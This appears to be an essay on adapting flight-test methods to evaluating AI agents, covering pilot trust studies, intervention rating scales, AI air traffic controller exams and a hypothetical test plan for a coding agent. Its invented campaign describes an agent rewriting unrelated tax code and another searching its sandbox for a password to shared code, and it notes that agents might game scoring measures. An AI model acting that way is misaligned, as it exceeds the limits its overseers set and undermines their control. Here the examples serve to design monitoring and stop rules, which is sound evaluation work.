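In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) flight-tested a system for calibrating pilots' attention, with partial funding from ACE. Participants carried out non-flying combat tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system. The researchers measured participants' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, task performance and trust increased and workload fell.

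The aircraft in this experiment really manoeuvred, but the AI agents were simulated, and participants flew as if one were in control. This is a reasonable way to study pilots, since researchers can test a cockpit system before anyone has an agent that is safe to fly. But the participants' trust is not evidence of how reliable any actual agent was.

The improvements in workload and task performance are good results in themselves, but the increase in trust is harder to judge. Suppose a display raises a pilot's estimate of an agent's success rate from 70% to 85%. If the agent actually succeeds 95% of the time, her error shrinks from 25 points to 10. If it succeeds 60% of the time, her error grows from 10 points to 25. Trust rises equally in both cases, but in the second the display has made her less safe. A display that calibrated trust would raise her estimate for the first agent and lower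 it for the second.

Better performance on the other tasks doesn't settle this either. A pilot who stops checking the agent will have more time for those tasks and may do very well at them until the agent makes a mistake. An experiment with planted faults could show whether an attention system helps pilots check the agent when it needs watching or just leads them to check it less.

### Stated trust and actual use

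*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a gap between what pilots say about automation and how they use it. Seventeen US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a desktop simulator. They simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications. They could switch on automation for any task, and a prompt suggested it when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% reliable in the others.

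Before the trials, the aviators answered a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation. After each trial, they answered another about their trust in this automation. Those who were more willing to trust automation in general also reported more trust after the trials. But neither questionnaire predicted whether they switched the automation on, whether they accepted a prompt or how long they left the automation running.

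The task itself made much more difference. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between stated trust and use, because a simple correlation would have to be about 0.48 to reach statistical significance. Ranes and colleagues have good reason to warn researchers not to rely on questionnaires alone, but they haven't shown that trust and use are unrelated. The aviators were also in no danger, so they had little to lose by using automation they did not fully trust.

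The aviators used the automation at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. An evaluator who graded agents only by how much people use them would have given these two systems nearly the same grade, even though one failed three times as often as the other.

How much someone uses automation also doesn't show how closely they watch it. More time with the automation on was associated with better task scores but not with lower workload, and Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring it. A gaze measure like the one in the dogfight experiment could test this. The Army team recorded eye movements but left them out of this analysis.

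The Army result also weakens the case for checking behavioural indicators against questionnaires, as Highland and colleagues did. If questionnaire answers predict behaviour poorly, agreement with them is limited evidence that a gaze or workload measure captures trust. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though. In the dogfights, an agent was already flying and the pilot's safety was at stake. The Army aviators sat at a desk and decided which of four tasks to hand over, so convenience may have mattered more to them than trust.

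Timing may matter too. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people, half of them military pilots, rate their trust from 1 to 5 throughout a mission. Participants sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet gave a confidence score for whether each of five contacts was a real target or a decoy, and the experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate. Participants could check a score by inspecting the data from individual aircraft. After they acted on a contact, the tablet showed whether it had been a target or a decoy.

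Scielzo and Lin conclude that the running ratings were diagnostic of trust. More importantly, they set the accuracy of the scores, so they could compare participants' trust with it. A rating of 5 while the scores were misleading would be clear overtrust. The Auto-GCAS pilots had compared their trust only with their own opinion of the system. But Scielzo and Lin's participants learned the truth soon after each decision, which would have helped them adjust their trust. A pilot in a real mission might not find out until much later, if at all.

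### Takeovers that had little to do with reliability

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons why people take control from a system that is working. It reviews more than 200 hours of testing by Ribbit, a Toronto company whose software can taxi, take off, fly and land a two-seat aeroplane. A pilot can supervise the software on board or from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of flights from 2021 to 2023, then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to let it continue.

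In this model, a person intervenes when the trust required exceeds their actual trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 for a whole flight. If cruising requires 0.3 and landing requires 0.8, she will take over for the landing even though her opinion of the system hasn't changed. The crews did report that landing required the most trust, because of the danger, the difficulty and the movement of the aircraft. Takeover counts from different phases of flight therefore aren't directly comparable.

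Taxiing required very little trust, but test pilots sometimes took over then too. The software accelerated and braked more gently than a person would, and the pilots became impatient. The engineers watching the same taxi run saw the system working as designed. An evaluator who counted these takeovers as failures would penalise the software for being slow.

During take-off, a sudden nose-down movement raised the pilots' stress and reduced their trust, even when the movement was safe. In cruise, the software always held its path more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride, and the pilots' trust gradually increased. In tests that deliberately shook the aircraft to measure its response, however, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control.

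These observations are useful, but the trust curves are weak evidence for the model. The crews reconstructed trust after the flights instead of recording it at the time, using clues such as the number and timing of takeovers and the position of the pilot's hands. The curves can't confirm that low trust caused the takeovers, because low trust was partly inferred from them. The participants had also flown the original tests, and most of the paper's authors worked for the company. Wang and colleagues call it a working paper and want future studies to measure trust under controlled conditions.

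### What a trust score can show about an agent

A trust score depends on the pilot, the display and the danger of the situation as well as on the agent. If testers keep the other factors constant, the score can show differences between agents that a success rate misses. Suppose two agents win equally often and break no rules, but the same pilots, under the same conditions, check one of them twice as much. That agent may be harder to predict, and it leaves the pilot less time for other tasks. This matters to developers because the agent is meant to free the pilot's attention.

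Evaluators can't tell from the trust score which of two agents is more reliable. The Army aviators used the 70% and 90% systems about equally, and a pilot can keep trusting an agent that flies smoothly right up to an error. A minimum trust score would also be a poor pass mark, because a developer could meet it by improving the display or the briefing without changing the agent. Evaluators need to measure reliability directly, with instruments and standards they set before the flight, and then check whether people's trust rises and falls with it.

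Takeovers are more useful to testers when the pilot explains why she took control. DARPA and the Air Force have flown F-16s with a kit that lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch, which makes takeovers easy to log. Testers could also ask for the reason right after each takeover. If the pilot feared a collision, testers may be able to use the recording or a simulation to check whether the agent was flying safely. If she only found the agent too slow, its developers can consider a different setting.

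## Rating scales and expert assessments made for autonomous systems

A Cooper-Harper rating measures the pilot's effort, so testers can't use it to assess an aircraft that an AI agent flies while a safety pilot watches. They have instead tried rating the harm that a takeover prevented, the pilot's confidence in the automation, and how well the agent's decisions match an expert's.

### The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale

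Robert Joslin, a former Marine Corps and Federal Aviation Administration test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). The evaluator rates each intervention by what would have happened without it.

The evaluator first determines whether the pilot intervened. Joslin counts as an intervention any action that keeps the flight safe by overriding what the automation is doing or by doing something it has ignored. If the pilot did not intervene, the evaluator records "No Pilot Action" and gives none of the six scores.

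If the pilot intervened, the evaluator decides whether the flight could have continued using normal procedures. If so, the condition is normal (Level 1). If not, the evaluator decides whether the safety of the aircraft or of any person was at stake. The condition is abnormal (Level 2) if it wasn't and an emergency (Level 3) if it was.

The last choice is between an existing procedure, such as one from a checklist or flight manual, and an "ad hoc" one that the pilot adapted or invented. Even switching two steps of a checklist makes a procedure ad hoc.

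| Score | Level | What the pilot's action avoided | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, normal | Inconvenience with no safety consequences | Existing |
| 2 | 1, normal | Same as 1 | Ad hoc |
| 3 | 2, abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | Existing |
| 4 | 2, abnormal | Same as 3 | Ad hoc |
| 5 | 3, emergency | Major damage to the aircraft, serious injury or death | Existing |
| 6 | 3, emergency | Same as 5 | Ad hoc |

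The wording of Level 2 is inconsistent. Joslin defines an abnormal condition as one in which nobody is in danger, but the harm avoided at that level includes minor injury. Two careful evaluators could therefore put the same event at different levels.

A 6 means that the pilot had to improvise, not that the situation was more dangerous than one scored 5. This is useful to developers because engineers can try to program a checklist that solved the problem, but they have nothing to copy if the pilot made up the solution. Joslin's examples of improvisation are two airline emergencies: the ditching in the Hudson River after geese disabled both engines, and the crash landing at Sioux City, where the crew had lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines. A rescue like these during a test of an AI agent would presumably score 6.

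### Scoring a reported event

In *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale for Identifying and Categorizing Pilot Contributions*, a talk at a flight test safety workshop in Fort Worth, Joslin (2026) added scoring rules. If the pilot has to intervene for any reason during take-off, departure, approach or landing, the event is rated Level 3, because even a simple correction is serious 50 feet above the ground. Any event involving a possible collision or an unusual attitude is also rated Level 3. Evaluators must give whole numbers. They exclude cases where pilots correct their own mistakes or each other's, or where a pilot and an air traffic controller correct each other.

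One of the events Joslin scored came from a pilot's safety report. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot along the planned path, indicated that the aircraft was on course for landing when it was not, and the pilot had to intervene to avoid missing the runway. Under the rule for critical phases, an intervention on approach is automatically Level 3. Without that rule, an evaluator might score the event 1, arguing that the crew could have followed the normal procedure of breaking off the approach and trying again. Joslin scored the event 5, which means he counted the pilot's correction as an existing procedure.

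The rule makes scoring easier but discards information. An agent that drifts slightly on ten approaches would get ten scores of 5, the same as an agent that would have missed the runway ten times.

Outside the critical phases, the score depends on context. In another report, an aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250, and Joslin gave the pilot's correction a 1 because it avoided only a violation. An audience member asked whether the scale measured safety or acceptability, since speeding in cruise breaks a rule without being critical to safety. Joslin replied that it covers both, and that the evaluator has to read the whole account because a speeding aircraft might be catching up with another one. This is sensible, but it makes the score depend partly on how much the pilot wrote down.

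Joslin intends flight testers to use the scale as they use a Cooper-Harper card. A flight test engineer or someone else who isn't flying fills in the card when the event happens and brings it to the debriefing. The card has room for a short note on the AI system and what the pilot did, which matters because an engineer can't fix the problem behind a rating of 5 without knowing its cause.

### The test on safety reports

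Flight-test reports are mostly proprietary, so Joslin tried the scale on voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A search for "automation" and "intervention", and their variants, produced 139 hits, many of which had nothing to do with a pilot overriding automation. *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, the abstract of the study, gives the number of relevant reports as 35.

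The scores ranged from 1 to 5. No report got a 6, the score for improvised responses to emergencies, so the study never tested that score, even though Joslin considers improvisation the main thing pilots still do better than machines. According to the abstract, the "preponderance" of interventions scored high, at the emergency level, but in his talk Joslin described "kind of an even split" between emergency and normal. Either way, some of the emergency scores may result from the rule for critical phases and not from what the automation was about to do.

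The reports also did not concern AI, as Joslin acknowledges, and the earliest dates from the 1980s. He used them as a stand-in for flight tests. Nobody checks the accuracy of such reports, and pilots choose whether to file them, so they can't show how often pilots need to intervene when automation goes wrong. One listener suggested a database of flight-test accidents, which would have been closer to the scale's intended use. Joslin had looked at it but doubted that its older cases were relevant to current technology, a doubt that also applies to some of the reports he used.

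Neither account mentions a second rater. Joslin told his audience that "a five is a five is a five", but one person's scores can't establish this. Suppose a second rater had agreed with him on the level of 28 of the 35 reports, or 80%. If both raters had put about half the reports at the emergency level and half at the normal level, they would have agreed on half of them by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be

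(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

which is well below the 0.85 or more that the trained annotators of desktop agents achieved in OSWorld-Pro. A second rater could have scored 35 short reports in a day or two. Without one, the study shows only that the scale's author can apply it to written accounts. The abstract calls the study preliminary, which is fair.

### Missed and needless interventions

The scale depends on the supervisor intervening at the right times. Suppose an agent passes 50 feet from a hillside while the safety pilot is looking at a map. The pilot does not intervene, so the evaluator records a flight with no inconvenience and no safety consequences.

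Needless interventions cause the opposite error. In the previous section's example, an agent would fly too close to its opponent on 5 of 100 approaches. A wary safety pilot took over 25 times, and a complacent one took over once. All these takeovers involve a possible collision, so the agent would get 25 scores at Level 3 with the wary pilot and one with the complacent pilot.

Joslin argues in Defense Acquisition Magazine that testers must validate each intervention to determine whether it maintained or reduced safety margins. This would remove the wary pilot's 20 needless takeovers, if testers can work out what the agent would have done next. Joslin doesn't explain how they should do that or who should decide. Validation also wouldn't find the four approaches that the complacent pilot should have stopped, because it applies only to interventions that took place. To find those, testers would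 have to check the recordings of every run against limits they set before the flight.

Even a reasonable intervention can be hard to score. Search overrode the YFQ-42A's agent after a wrong turn, partly because another unexpected turn might have caused a collision. An evaluator could score the intervention 1, since the aircraft only had to return to a planned heading, or 5, since a collision was possible. The scale needs a rule for how likely a harm has to be before it affects the score.

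### An autonomous helicopter that met its requirements

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu (2021) compared an agent's decisions with the ones a qualified pilot would have made, rather than rating only the moments when a pilot took over. Costello and Xu were at the University of Maryland, and Jewell was a test pilot at Aurora Flight Sciences, which built the system.

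The system flew a modified UH-1 helicopter and had to choose a landing site in unprepared terrain, then land there. US Navy and Marine Corps pilots use a checklist for this task, covering the landing zone's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the helicopter's spare power. The team evaluated the system on all of these except elevation and power. The system scanned the ground with a laser sensor for a clear area 10 metres in radius, with another 10 metres between that area and any obstacle. A safety pilot was on board every flight.

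The flights were demonstrations for the Office of Naval Research. Costello and colleagues later analysed 21 of them as if they had been formal certification tests. They treated six flights in Virginia as developmental testing, the stage at which a system has to meet its contract. The test team placed equipment cases in the landing zones as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the helicopter's path to see whether the helicopter would break off its approach. Costello and colleagues set a pass mark of 25 autonomous landings with no safety problems, and the system made 33.

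Fifteen flights at a Marine base in the California desert served as operational testing. Marines chose the landing zones, and the standard was whether the safety pilot agreed with the software's choices. The system made 46 more autonomous landings, including one in a dust cloud that hid the ground from the crew.

The software also made some poor choices. When Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, it treated the sandbags as obstacles and picked another place. It rejected landing zones because of shrubs and tumbleweeds, since it counted anything taller than 11 inches as an obstacle. A pilot would know that the wind from the rotor would blow many of these plants away. To complete one water delivery, the safety pilot had to take over and land by hand.

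Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior naval officers who certify helicopter pilots. The officers all agreed that the system was not capable of making decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues concluded that the system would have passed developmental testing and failed operational testing, although none of its landing decisions would have been unsafe.

This is good evidence that a system can meet every written requirement and still be unsuitable for its job. It is weaker evidence for Costello and colleagues' explanation that the system lacked "judgment". The contract required a much larger clear area than the helicopter needed, and they acknowledge that this margin, which engineers could fix by changing a number, may have caused some of the landing-zone rejections. The sandbags are a better example of missing judgment, because the software would have needed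 to understand why somebody had put them there.

The same safety pilot flew on every flight, so the team couldn't tell whether another pilot would have agreed with the software more often. The ratings were also coarse, with one yes or no for each question per flight. They show agreement on every applicable question for 13 of the 15 flights. Yet on one of those 13, the software accepted only two of the four landing zones it examined, and the pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in a zone the software had rejected.

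Some takeovers had nothing to do with faults. On one flight in Virginia, the pilot disengaged the system to land closer to high-ranking officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. Under Joslin's rule, an evaluator who looked only at the phase of flight would put this takeover at Level 3, which is a good argument for his requirement to validate each intervention.

The team also graded the system's deficiencies as test pilots do for any aircraft. A "part 1" deficiency prevents the mission or could cause a major accident, a "part 2" deficiency needs human action to overcome, and a "part 3" deficiency is a nuisance. In the Virginia flights, the team found two part 2 and two part 3 deficiencies. One part 2 deficiency was that the software stopped searching once it found an acceptable landing spot, even if a better one was nearby. This method needs no changes for an AI agent because the tester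 grades the fault's effect on the mission rather than the effort of flying.

### Rating confidence in the automation

The US Navy has long had automation that lands a jet on an aircraft carrier without the pilot touching the controls. *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (Costello and Xu, 2021, *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*) describes how the Navy adapted the Cooper-Harper scale to test this automation. Test pilots give the system a Pilot Quality Rating, which expresses their confidence that it will land the jet. Lower ratings are better, and the Navy certifies a system only if it gets a 3 or less. Engineers also use the ratings when they adjust the system.

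The helicopter's test team borrowed this scale. On one flight, the helicopter was flying dangerously close to some trees, and the safety pilot took control and gave a rating of 5. On a later flight, he took control to avoid hitting trees and gave a rating of 6. The team then made the system wait before moving, to give its processors more time to build a picture of the surroundings. They saw no more problems of this kind.

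The two ratings distinguish a worrying path from a nearly disastrous one. On Joslin's scale, both paths would fall at Level 3, and the choice between 5 and 6 would depend only on whether the pilot improvised. The ratings on the two scales happen to be similar here, but they measure different things and aren't comparable.

These takeovers don't appear in the landing study, which covered only the landing part of 21 flights and reported no landings aborted for safety reasons. A reader who knew only that result would think the helicopter had been safer than it was. Evaluators should therefore rate the whole task, or at least say which part they left out.

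A confidence rating, like other measures of trust, can be good even when the system is unreliable. The Navy reduces this risk by asking trained test pilots about one narrow task that they have just watched the system perform. But Costello and Xu don't report how closely pilots' ratings agree or how well the ratings predict later failures, so the pass mark of 3 is based on the Navy's practice and not on a published measurement.

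Costello and Xu also used expert opinion to set a numerical limit. They simulated an autonomous aircraft that relied on several sensors to track a threat, and made the sensors gradually less accurate. Experts judged how far the tracked position could be from the true one before the aircraft could no longer make a sound decision. From these judgments, Costello and Xu derived two inequalities that define when the sensors are good enough. A computer can then apply such a limit to thousands of runs, but the limit is only as good as the experts' opinion and applies only to that scenario.

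### Examining AI agents as trainee air traffic controllers

The most thorough assessment of this kind comes from air traffic control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an exam based on the first course for new controllers at NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK. The national regulator sets the course's core requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors chose which parts should apply to a machine.

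Human trainees are graded on six competencies. The agents' exam covers four of them:

- Safety means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, by methods that leave room for error.
- Controlling is giving effective instructions.
- Planning is seeing conflicts early and preparing for them.
- Coordination is handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

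Carvell and colleagues left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience.

Agents can practise without limit on about 30 exercises. The exam uses three other, unseen exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report with evidence for the grades. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor has no fixed pass mark. A few isolated slips are unlikely to fail an agent, but a repeated error may. An agent needs a satisfactory mark in every competency to pass.

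Two prototypes took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths. The developers revised Hawk, and it took the exam again in August.

| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
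| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety result best shows what the experts added. Falcon always kept aircraft at least the minimum distances apart, so it would have scored perfectly on an automated test that counted violations. The assessor still marked its safety unsatisfactory because in several situations it had not *ensured* that the aircraft would stay apart. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if they give no more.

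Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet and another has to climb through that height on a crossing path. The controller can clear the second aircraft to 29,000 feet, let the two cross, and then clear it higher. Or the controller can clear it straight to 35,000 feet, expecting it to be well above the first aircraft by the time they cross. If both plans work, an evaluator who looks only at the outcome will give them the same score, even though the second would have failed if the pilot had responded slowly or the aircraft had climbed more slowly than expected.

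The written reports also helped Hawk's developers. In January, the assessor listed three cases in which aircraft had not reached their agreed exit heights, and noted that Hawk's plans did not always reflect the bigger picture. The developers made Hawk give more priority to exit heights and look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft reached its exit height, and the assessor noted that Hawk was positioning aircraft early to make room for climbs and descents. This is much better evidence that expert feedback is useful than Shield AI's account of the pilots' remark about closing speed, because Carvell and colleagues published the comments and grades from before and after the change.

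The result still doesn't prove that the experts were necessary, because a computer could have counted the missed exit heights. If the August exam used the same three exercises, the January feedback may have helped Hawk with those exercises in particular. Carvell and colleagues also don't report hiding from the assessor that the agent had been revised. The comments on planning are stronger evidence that experts were needed, because they are harder to replace with a count.

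### How far the instructors agreed

Unlike Joslin and Costello et al., Carvell et al. measured inter-rater reliability. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. The researchers shuffled the scores at random many times and never got close to this much agreement. The instructors were also about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people, which is encouraging for applying human standards to machines.

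The two statistics are nearly the same evidence. For m raters whose average rank correlation is ρ,

W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With seven raters and a correlation of 0.59, W is 0.65. Even if the instructors' grades had been unrelated, W would have been about 0.14.

Carvell and colleagues call an agreement of 0.59 strong, but "moderate" would be more accurate for a single instructor. If 0.59 is roughly the reliability of one instructor's grades, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.81 for the average of three. In the exam, one instructor watches each run, so a team comparing two agents of similar ability should have several instructors grade the same recordings. The study measured agreement between instructors, but the assessor gives the final verdict, and the study did not test whether a second assessor would have reached the same one.

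The researchers checked that the simulator was realistic enough for the exam by replaying trainees' instructions from the college's own simulators and comparing the flight paths. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within half the minimum separation distances of their original paths. The researchers examined the rest by hand to make sure that no conflict had appeared or disappeared.

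Now that the instructors have explained what they mean by ensured separation, a program could check part of it. After each instruction, it could simulate the next several minutes with no further instructions, vary the wind and the pilots' reaction times, and count how often two aircraft come too close. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical measures of good controlling and have experts judge the behaviour of agents trained on them. Experts would still be needed even if a program did most of the grading, because an agent might learn to score well on these measures while controlling traffic in a way that no instructor would accept.

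## Applying the methods to software agents

NATS instructors could grade AI agents because their profession already had an exam for trainees. Evaluators of an agent that repairs a company's software have no such exam to adapt, so they would have to write the standards themselves. O'Connor's article suggests a starting point.

### O'Connor's case

In 2023, O'Connor, then a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, argued that AI developers should take three lessons from flight testing: write standards that cover the human operator as well as the machine, test on realistic tasks, and expand the envelope step by step.

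His model for a standard is the US military's document on flying qualities, which specifies how an aircraft should behave on its own and with a pilot in control. Developers could work towards an equivalent for AI by sharing what they learn about failures. A consortium of companies and public bodies could maintain the standard, which would be stricter for a medical system than for one that picks recipes.

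Envelope expansion starts in what O'Connor calls the "heart of the envelope". A new aircraft's first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. O'Connor wants an AI system's envelope to define where people may use it and which behaviour is acceptable. Limiters in the software would enforce the envelope or at least alert the operator, and testers would recheck it as the system and its surroundings changed.

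He concedes that an AI system's possible states are far harder to pin down than those of even the most complex aircraft. He does not know whether this is inherent to AI or whether testers just lack the right instruments and decades of practice. He also grants that software companies tolerate more risk because developers can fix software much faster than a flawed prototype aircraft, and because AI failures had rarely killed anyone. He is encouraged by medicine, where researchers have learned a great deal about an equally complicated system, the human body. Medicine uses a form of build-up, since the first trials of a drug usually start with small doses, but it also relies heavily on counting outcomes in large groups. This suggests that evaluators of AI agents will need many repeated runs as well as careful steps.

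The invented campaign below applies O'Connor's proposal to an agent that maintains a company's billing software. O'Connor doesn't work through an example or mention pilot rating scales, so the ratings are an addition to his proposal.

### An envelope for a coding agent

An aircraft's envelope has axes such as speed and altitude. The team testing the coding agent chooses four axes of its own:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
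|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the code and suggest changes | Change a sealed-off copy | Change the company's shared code | Change the live billing service |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Delete the copy | Restore a backup within an hour | Some effects are permanent |
| Task length for a skilled programmer | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Unfamiliarity | A fault like those in earlier tests | A new kind of fault in the same program | A different program | A different program with no documentation |

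Permissions and reversibility are separate. An agent with wide permissions may do only things that are easy to undo, such as changing the colour of a button on the live site. An agent that can only email customers has narrow permissions, but nobody can unsend its emails.

Four axes with four levels each give 256 combinations. If the team starts with every axis at its lowest level and raises one axis by one level at a time, it reaches the highest level on all four in 12 steps, having tested 13 combinations, or about 5% of the total. It can skip any of the other 243 that the company doesn't intend to allow. The team should raise task length and unfamiliarity first, while the agent is still working in a sealed-off copy, because a failure there wastes only time. It should widen permissions once it knows how the agent behaves on hard tasks.

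This plan still assumes that an agent that succeeds at one task will probably succeed at a similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested that assumption on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

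That drop probably overstates the problem for a coding agent. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a coding agent seldom needs. They also tested single answers, not long tasks with tools. Still, the questions were easy, and a flight tester would look for the heart of the envelope among easy tasks. An AI agent may therefore fail in the middle of its envelope as well as at the edges.

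The team can look for holes in the envelope by testing variants of a task at every step. For an invoice that rounds a total wrongly, it might write four versions of the task, one each for discounts, refunds, foreign currency and split payments, and run each version five times. If the agent fails three of the 20 runs and all three involve refunds, the team can exclude refunds from the envelope. The 85% pass rate alone would not show that the failures all involved refunds.

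### The test card

The card for the one-hour tasks might read:

| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether the agent can repair a rounding fault that would take a skilled programmer an hour |
| Entry conditions | Results from the 15-minute tasks reviewed; agent's version and instructions recorded; fresh copy of the code and empty memory for every run; a programmer has solved each variant within the limits; an attempt to reach the internet from inside the copy has failed |
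| Prediction | 18 of 20 runs meet the adequate standard; accept 15 to 20 |
| Steps | 1. Give the agent the task and its limits in writing. 2. Complete 20 runs with a live monitor and no human help. 3. Have three reviewers supervise one further run each. 4. Collect their ratings and comments before they see any test results. |
| Limits | Billing folder only; no changes to existing tests; no network; no use of passwords |
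| Stop criteria | Any attempt to cross a limit; failure of the monitor; fewer than 15 successful runs |
| Data | Every command and file change; the final state of the code; each intervention and the reason for it |

The team bases its prediction on the agent's results with shorter tasks and on earlier versions of the agent, not on physics, so the prediction is much less reliable than a predicted damping ratio. The accepted range allows for chance. If the agent's true success rate is 90% and the runs are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that fewer than 15 of 20 will succeed.

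*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) adapts US defence test methods to systems built on language models. O'Brien points out that the usual statistics for pass-or-fail trials require the trials to be interchangeable and not to influence one another. An agent that remembers an earlier run breaks this condition, so the card requires an empty memory. The four variants aren't strictly interchangeable either, so the team should report results for each one as well as the total.

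The performance standards apply to the finished work:

| | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | All 40 pass | The 30 tests of invoice totals pass |
| Files changed without need | None | No more than 2 |
| Running time | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Agent's account of what it did | Matches the record | Matches the record |

The last row is the same in both columns because a supervisor who can't rely on the agent's account has to check everything. The programmer who solved the task beforehand also checks the hidden tests, since a faulty test can reject a correct repair.

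### Three reviewers rate the supervision

Each reviewer supervises one run and then answers three questions modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale. Could I keep the agent within its limits? Did it reach adequate performance with a tolerable amount of supervision? Was it satisfactory without improvement? The answers lead to a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), as a pilot's do.

Suppose all three runs meet the desired standard and the reviewers give ratings of 3, 4 and 7. The reviewer who gave the 7 explains that the agent kept trying to rewrite the tax calculation, which had nothing to do with the rounding fault, so she had to read every command before approving it. The other two don't mention this problem, but the recordings show that the agent changed the tax calculation in their runs too, and that they approved the changes without reading them.

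The median of 4 would therefore be misleading. Two reviewers found the agent easy to supervise because they weren't supervising it closely, and the hidden tests did not cover tax. The comments and recordings are more informative than the median. The team should add tests of the tax calculation, treat the 7 as the best-informed rating, and have the agent's developers correct the habit before the agent proceeds.

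Real reviewers might not do even this well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, then turned the scores into 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the agreement beyond chance is 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model agreed 60% of the time, or 0.2 on the same scale.

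A test team would find it hard to match even the 77%, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. A team deciding whether an agent may change the company's shared code can't leave out the close cases. However, judging a proposal requires forecasting how useful research will be, while a reviewer of the coding agent reports on work that has just happened. Reviewers might therefore agree more on supervision ratings, but nobody has measured this.

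*TASTE* also conflicts with flight-test practice on whether raters should discuss their scores. Its researchers talked through their disagreements and then revised their scores, a step that Baig and colleagues consider important for getting high agreement. Harper and Cooper keep pilots from discussing ratings until they have finished. The coding team can do both if it records the separate ratings first and keeps them alongside the revised ones, so that the third reviewer's 7 stays on record even if two inattentive reviewers persuade her to change it.

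Reviewers' standards can also drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. He wrote a script to check his consistency and found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's experience, but it supports the flight testers' practice of including repeats without telling the rater.

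Models that do poorly on *TASTE* may still be useful to a test team. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate agent doing the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score. *TasteVal* scores the results of the experiments, while *TASTE* scores agreement with human opinion. A model may therefore be good at picking the next test points, where results soon show whether it chose well, but poor at deciding how much supervision is too much.

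### Applying the stop rule

Suppose the developers correct the tax habit, the one-hour runs go well on a second attempt, and the team moves on to longer tasks:

| Task length | Predicted successes in 20 runs | Measured successes | Attempts to cross a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 days | 11 | Not yet run | Not yet run |

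At four hours, the number of successes matches the prediction exactly. But in one successful run, the agent searched the copy for a password to the company's shared code, found none, and then finished the repair. The card requires the team to stop, whereas an evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would count this run as a success and continue.

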